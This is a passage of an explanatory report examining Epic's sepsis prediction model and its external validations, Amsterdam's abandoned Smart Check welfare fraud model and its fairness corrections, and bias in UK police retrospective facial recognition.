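The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other two thirds. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so 12% of the alerts were right and staff had to check about eight patients to find one case. Those alerts covered 18% of all stays. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did better than chance. The absence of an alert gave little reassurance, since 5.4% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

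### Epic's reply

Epic responded that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to look at many patients. In a statement Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's own recommended range, and a hospital using a higher one would have missed at least as many sepsis cases. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC of 0.63.

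The company made a better point when it argued that the model, used in real time, would probably have found 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might have missed. These patients had an alert but did not get antibiotics in time. They were 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, not 7% of those whom clinicians missed, as Jercich writes. Staff would have had to follow up about 38 flagged stays to find each of them. A hospital might accept that for a disease as deadly as sepsis, if it had enough nurses to do the checks.

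Most of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that Epic had developed the model by counting every case billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. He also objected that Epic had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as not having it. Using readmission or, as discussed later, cost as a stand-in for medical need has the same kind of flaw.

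Singh criticized Epic for using a definition of sepsis that matters little to patients, not for miscalculating. His team's definition also relied partly on diagnosis codes, but it counted a code only if measurements showed inflammation and a failing organ within six hours of each other.

### Scores that came too late

Timing affects the result as much as the definition does. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

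| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign that staff suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe an infection is. In 85% of hospital stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. If we count only the scores from before the first order, 5% of the alerts were right. About 5% of all patients had sepsis, so patients with an alert at that stage were no more likely to have it than the average patient.

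Epic's model uses antibiotics as an input, so a prescription can raise the score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects some of the input data encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The chest X-ray model that recognised drains had a similar weakness, because it did best on patients whom doctors had already treated.

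Another possible explanation is that the model has less data early in a stay, with a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits, leaving out all orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the drop in Epic's model may be due to the earlier hour alone. The rest is consistent with a score that reflects what doctors have already decided. Either way, the score did not give staff a useful warning before they acted.

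The alert's measured sensitivity depends on the time window used. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Of the 5,433 patients who had sepsis at any point in their visit or hospital stay, 2,253 had an alert, a sensitivity of 41%. Epic recommends a six-hour window, but only 550 patients developed sepsis within six hours after the alert. The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for this window.

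That figure is 550 out of 3,730. The calculation counts the 1,703 septic patients whose alert fell outside the window as not having sepsis. Adding them back to the denominator, for a total of 5,433, lowers sensitivity to 10%. The share of alerts that were right also depends on the window, and is 31% for the whole stay but 8% for six hours.

Half the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The paper's timing analysis counts 1,126 alerts in the six hours before sepsis, about twice the 550 in its main result, and the paper does not explain the difference. The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used in defining sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was.

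### Worse where patients are sicker

Performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of the three factors matters most, especially as all three are likely to be common in large referral centres. Hospitals with many septic patients have the most use for a warning, but an average over all of Epic's customers would hide that the model performed worst there.

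Later studies have confirmed that the first version of the model usually performs worse than Epic reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health, pooled 22 outside studies of five Epic prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients and 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The 22 studies differed widely in their patients and methods, so 0.65 is a poor guide to any one hospital's results. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to an independent validation of its current sepsis model at four health systems.

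### The second version

Epic released the current model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it is much harder to read than the original formula. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection with worsening organ function. A hospital can retrain the model on its own records before using it.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. They set each health system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

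| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

On the same patients, the original model had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. The new model also depended less on what staff had already noticed. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median lead time before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

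One hospital's result is little help to another because the same threshold can catch a different share of cases. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory but would have caught a smaller share at Michigan. The last row of the table also matters. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of septic patients the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

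By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Testing before switch-on

A hospital can most safely learn how a model performs on its own patients by running it silently, storing the scores without showing them to staff. The alerts then can't influence the treatments that researchers later use to decide who had sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. The researchers trained the second version on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023 and tested it on 198,494 from 2024.

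Researchers scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis and the model's AUC was 0.89. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, the rate was 1.2% and the AUC 0.94. Under the definition used for public health surveillance, the rate was 2.0% and the AUC 0.85. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model based on its AUC could therefore choose between three quite different figures. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of those patients had sepsis.

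Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not drop significantly when they counted only scores from before staff acted. That is fair for cultures and antibiotics, but the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped counting at the first lactate order. Their results also help explain the variation between hospitals. The model's AUC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Almost everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, so the readings are less useful for telling patients apart.

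Silent testing at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital group near Boston, gave a less favourable result. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score. When they tested whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, for every hour of every stay, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

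Time since admission probably explains part of this drop. Nearly three quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and an hour-by-hour comparison does not reward a model for scoring new arrivals higher. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, though, so the second figure is closer to what they experience. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alarm muted a later correct one.

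The Tufts data also contain a subgroup failure. At a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation, the results by age were:

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |

The model missed about two thirds of the septic patients under 34, though there were only 54 such cases, so the margin of error is about 13 points. Among patients over 69, it wrongly flagged nearly a third of those without sepsis. Sepsis is ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so even a good model with a single alert threshold would show differences in this direction. But the model also ranked older patients by risk less accurately, as its lower AUC for them shows. Differences by sex and race were smaller.

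The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues audited fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It found no major differences beyond those it linked to how common sepsis was in each group. The audit compared AUCs and typical scores but not missed cases at the hospital's threshold, which can differ between groups with similar AUCs. In the Tufts data, the two younger groups had almost the same AUC, but their sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points.

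### Whether patients benefited

These accuracy figures don't measure whether alerts change what happens to patients, and there is little evidence on that question. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who look harder for sepsis may find milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

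A model can be of some use even if it performs worse than its vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where an alert prompted staff to meet immediately about the patient. Its abstract does not name the vendor. The model predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported, but after the alerts began, septic children received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, though this difference could be due to chance. The meetings may have helped as much as the model's predictions.

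### A model tested in the open

Duke Health developed its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and its researchers published a test of it at Summa Health, a community health system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to 205,005 emergency department encounters there. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, so the model still performed well outside the hospital that built it.

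This does not prove that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model. The test covered only emergency departments, where Epic's second version also does best, while the Michigan figure of 0.63 is for whole hospital stays. The data were from 2020 and 2021, and although the test was external, it was not independent, because several of the researchers had worked on the model at Duke. False alarms probably remain a problem. Sepsis Watch's area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alerts that are right, averaged over all thresholds, was between 0.18 and 0.25. Mass General Brigham measured 0.24 for Epic's second version. Duke's approach did provide a published result from an outside hospital, whose patients a buyer could compare with its own.

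### A duty to disclose

In 2022 the documentation for Epic's models was still incomplete. *Assessment of adherence to reporting guidelines by commonly used clinical prediction models* (Lu, Callahan, Patel et al., 2022) checked the documents for 12 Epic models against 220 items from 15 sets of reporting guidelines. The median completion rate was 39%. Many of the documents could have said more about subjects including external validation and fairness. Epic updated its documentation after receiving the results.

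In December 2023, the US health department finalised a rule known as HTI-1. From January 2025, it requires developers of federally certified health record software to give users a set list of facts about any prediction tool they supply with it. The list includes the tool's purpose, inputs and training data, the steps taken to make it fair, and its performance on outside data. Unlike device approval, HTI-1 sets no minimum standard of accuracy. For some items, including external validation, developers may state that no information is available.

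In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. The proposal has no effect until the department adopts a final rule.

With such a list in 2018, a hospital could have seen that antibiotics were an input and asked how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset. A careful reader might then have suspected that the score followed doctors' decisions. Epic maintains that its customers could already see how the model worked, so the list might have helped them more by showing a blank entry under external validation, which any buyer would understand. Researchers and patients would have gained less, since the detailed list goes to the software's users. Hospitals would still have had to test the model on their own patients to find the threshold they needed, which was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, because no document from Epic could have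 provided it.

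## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and a correction that did not hold

Amsterdam knew much more about its welfare fraud model than hospitals knew about Epic's sepsis alert, which they bought with little independent evidence. The city built the model itself, chose a type that people can read, and tested it on its own residents. The tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often, and the city corrected this. But when the city tried the corrected model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants, and the city abandoned it.

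The city called the model Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch). The city gave the code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists describe the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and present their statistics in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

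European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists wrote tests for officials to run on the real data, and the officials sent back only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could not recreate its original split between training and test records. The new results differed from the earlier ones by more than rounding error, but the main findings were the same.

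### What the model scored

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures cited in the Pulitzer Center article. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

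Amsterdam also wanted to avoid another scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile parents who received child care benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud because it includes honest mistakes. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, lists data on housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The model used 15 features drawn from such data, including the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

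The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up, so an official can see how much an applicant's assets or number of addresses contributed to the total. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, report that the city chose it for this reason. They point out that the way the model arrives at each feature's score is still a black box, and that the city could justify a selection only in statistical terms that few applicants would follow. The city also did not explain why it had passed over simpler methods, such as fixed rules. Finding out which groups the model would wrongly flag required counting its errors, because the 15 scores did not show this.

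The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

### Who approved and who objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. Officials also presented it in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. After the council criticized the plan, officials cut the number of variables and dropped age. But the council stopped cooperating after six months, and in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

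The council also argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. A rare target does lead to many false alarms, as in the earlier clinic example. But Smart Check was designed to flag mistakes as well as fraud, so its target cases made up more than 3% of applications, and false alarms were somewhat less of a problem.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had advised the city informally on its AI systems. He objected to judging people by data on past behaviour at all. He also warned that correcting for migration background could leave the model unfair to a smaller group, such as migrant women in certain postcodes, and that this unfairness would be hard to detect. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

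### Bias in the first version

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that all groups should bear this harm equally.

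By this measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, men 14% more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

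The City of Amsterdam had just published guidance on bias, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which attributes it in many cases to a model's use of sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use age, gender or nationality, but it was still biased. Meuwese and colleagues explain that every feature correlates to some degree with a protected trait, so removing obvious proxies reduces bias but does not eliminate it.

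Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model on several measures. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of non-cases wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
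| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants worth investigating | 47% | 60% |
| Share of cases flagged (sensitivity) | 44% | 59% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth because flags on them were more often mistaken.

### How reweighting works

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others in the total error a model learns to reduce. The city gave more weight to Western applicants who were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less weight to the other two combinations.

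A standard method sets each weight to the number of records expected if nationality and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In this example, which uses invented counts, 43% of Western and 60% of non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy".

| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 260 | 1.15 | 300 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 340 | 0.88 | 300 |
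| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.83 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.25 | 200 |

After weighting, exactly half of each group is labeled worth investigating. A feature that only indicates nationality no longer helps predict the label, so training does not push the model to rely on it. This is a good correction if the original difference came from prejudiced caseworkers. If the groups really do differ, the weights make the model's scores too low for one group and too high for the other. The records alone cannot show which is the case.

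On test data, the correction made the share of applicants wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Other gaps remained or grew, including the one between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong already faced a higher risk of being flagged than non-parents, and reweighting widened the difference. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

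### Why the measures cannot all agree

That last result has a mathematical explanation. For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the formula, FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that are true cases. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right, and TPR (true positive rate) is sensitivity. The model correctly flags a share p × TPR of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the share of non-cases, 1 − p, gives the FPR.

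Suppose a model is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 60% of its flags are correct and it catches 70% of cases. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so the model catches 350 of the 500 cases and wrongly flags 233 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so it catches 140 of the 200 cases and wrongly flags 93 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 12%. An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged, even though the share of correct flags and the share of cases caught are the same in both groups.

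The same happens with Amsterdam's figures. If sensitivity had been 50% and flags had been right 63% of the time in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 26% for Dutch and 44% for non-Dutch applicants, almost exactly what the original model produced.

Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as White people. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that high ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among the Black defendants.

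The formula proves that when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have equal PPV, equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates at once. A model with better information can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore claims more than the formula proves when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

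The city's measure can miss a disparity between groups because it divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who were worth investigating. If the original model had wrongly flagged 14% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the city would have called it fair. But only 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so among these people the risk of a wrong flag would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants.

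### The live pilot

Amsterdam piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the city's register gives April through July. According to the register, an enforcement officer first decided whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second officer carried it out, and an employee of another department made the final decision. Staff received instructions and training meant to prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

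The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a difference the city had not checked for.

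In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

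The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes Smart Check as treating almost all groups more equally than the existing process and selecting applications better than staff do. The city expected both results before the pilot. The pilot contradicted those expectations, but a resident who relied on the entry would not learn this.

### What may have gone wrong

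The surplus of flags is the easiest part to explain. The model was trained on records in which about half the people were worth investigating. If the true figure among new applicants was nearer the 7% that caseworkers flagged, then by Bayes' theorem a score of 0.56 meant a risk of about 9%. In that case, the city was investigating people whose risk was barely above average. This calculation assumes that both the people worth investigating and everyone else looked the same among new applicants as in the training data. That is doubtful, because the training data contained only people who had already come under investigation, and none of the ordinary applications that caseworkers approve without further checks.

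Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher threshold would easily have solved this problem, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. However, a low threshold can reverse a gap in the city's measure. A model that flags everyone wrongly flags all applicants who are not worth investigating, which in the table above means 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged about equal shares of the two groups at the test threshold. If Dutch applicants in the pilot were again less often worth investigating, flagging many more people would have pushed their share above the non-Dutch share. This may account for part of the reversal, but nobody has shown how much.

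Reweighting could also have overcorrected if the difference it removed was real. That does not directly explain why the gap between men and women also reversed, even though the city had never corrected for sex.

Chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, a difference of 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.1. The gap would exceed its margin only if the model had wrongly flagged more than about 18% of the men. Another year of testing would have helped settle this, but it would have exposed more applicants to a model that might be discriminating.

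The labels are the most serious problem. If caseworkers used to refer women and Dutch nationals for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. A model trained on those outcomes as labels would learn to treat features common among these groups as signs of a harmless application. It would then be too lenient with them and too strict with men and migrants, as the first version was. In the pilot, the model's errors resembled the caseworkers' old ones, and city staff again decided which flags were wrong. The reversal could therefore be partly due to how staff judged the files.

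A longer trial alone could not have separated these causes. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current human selection to compare it with. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application in parallel, but the city evidently could not use those reviews as a benchmark. The city could have first run the reweighted model on new applications without acting on its results, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis alert, while investigating a random sample of all applicants. Chest X-ray models that researchers had corrected at one hospital likewise developed new gaps at another, so success on old records was weak evidence that the correction would work on new ones.

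### Rotterdam, where nobody ran the test

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to reinvestigate. Meuwese and colleagues report that the city picked a more complex type of model because it had performed best in testing. The model combined over 60 features in ways only a statistician could trace. The features included postcode, literacy and officials' impressions of how assertive or professional a person seemed. The training data did not represent young people properly.

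Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In 2023, six years after the model came into use, the journalists found that it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Amsterdam, by contrast, found the first bias in its own model before that model had affected anyone. Amsterdam's openness also made outside checks easier, since Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material in earlier investigations. France's social security agency, CNAF, also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners are taking the agency to court.

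Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation with ties to all three of the Meuwese article's authors, asked a committee of experts and stakeholders to assess the Rotterdam case. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), the committee accepted risk profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions but rejected Rotterdam's type of model as too hard to explain. It also wanted cities to select some people at random, which would give them outcomes for people whom neither a caseworker nor a model had singled out. Amsterdam's training data lacked such outcomes.

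### Whether the process worked

Some of those involved think Amsterdam did what a careful government should. It tested the model, made the results available to outsiders and stopped after a few months, before the model could affect many more people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, regrets that the city then simply went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why we should hold a model to a higher standard than the people it replaces, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

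The critics think the city should never have reached the pilot. De Zwart says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. He would prefer a model that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thinks the tests and protocols obscured political questions that elected representatives should have debated, such as when profiling is justified. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as its example, reports that a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of them.

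The pilot supports the first view on one point, since tests on old data had suggested that the model was ready and only live use showed that it was not. It also supports the critics, because a model that finds no more errors than caseworkers do puts applicants at risk without benefiting them. The pilot does not prove that the task is impossible, since the threshold was probably wrong and the labels were poor, and a better-built model might have done more. But better labels would require investigating people at random, including many who had done nothing wrong, and the city had started the project to investigate fewer such people.

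Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI again to assess welfare applicants. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times.

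## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

Police chiefs in the United Kingdom learned in 2024 that the software that helps them identify suspects from photographs was biased. They kept using it, whereas Amsterdam abandoned its fraud model when a trial showed bias. For a few weeks the police ran the software at a stricter setting that greatly reduced the bias, but they went back to the old setting because forces complained of too few leads. The public and the data protection regulator learned of the bias only at the end of 2025.

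British police use facial recognition in three ways. Live recognition scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone on the spot and searches for a match. In retrospective recognition, police try to identify a person in an existing picture. Every force in England and Wales uses retrospective recognition, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The 2024 finding concerned retrospective searches.

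### How a search works

An investigator starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. A trained operator uses facial recognition software to compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores each photograph's similarity to the probe and returns a candidate list of the most similar ones. If police have set a threshold, the list excludes photographs that score below it, so it may be empty. Without a threshold, the software always returns candidates, even if police have never photographed the suspect.

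According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the operator then examines the candidates by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who checks it again and must find other evidence before acting. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

A search can miss a suspect whose photograph is in the database, or it can list a stranger when the suspect's photograph is not there. The correct match rate, a form of sensitivity, is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right photograph. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return any photograph.

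A false positive puts the person wrongly included on the candidate list at risk. They are in the database because police once detained them, and they may now become a suspect in an unrelated crime. The person in the probe image is not harmed and may even benefit if police pursue someone else. The software mostly confuses people of the same ethnicity and sex, so false positives in searches for Black women mainly endanger other Black women in the database.

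Live facial recognition puts passers-by at risk of a false match. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that the Metropolitan Police's cameras matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother in February 2024. Officers stopped him, questioned him and threatened to arrest him. The High Court dismissed his challenge to the force's policy in April 2026.

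### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the database's Cognitec software. The laboratory published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' agencies and the police cadets. It placed one custody-style photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

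The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style photograph in the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, so it was almost always right for every group. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with that photograph removed, so any result above the threshold was a mistake.

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
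|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall rate for Black volunteers was 5.5%, but it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for volunteers in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

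Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive but lowered the correct match rate unevenly, to 97.9% for Asian, 91.3% for White and 86.9% for Black volunteers. Black men had the lowest rate, at 83.0%.

As with the heart model described earlier, the same threshold affected groups differently because their scores were distributed differently. The software tended to give photographs of two different Black women a higher similarity score than photographs of two different White men. A shortage of Black women's faces in the training data could cause this, but nobody can confirm that by submitting photographs and reading the scores.

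The groups were small, with only 60 Black women among the volunteers. These women account for nearly 600 searches, but the searches are not independent, because a woman who resembles someone in the database is likely to produce a false positive in several of her photographs. The laboratory's standard error gives a margin of about 5 percentage points, so the true rate for Black women at a threshold of 0.8 could plausibly be 5% or 15%. Independent searches would have made the margin about half as wide.

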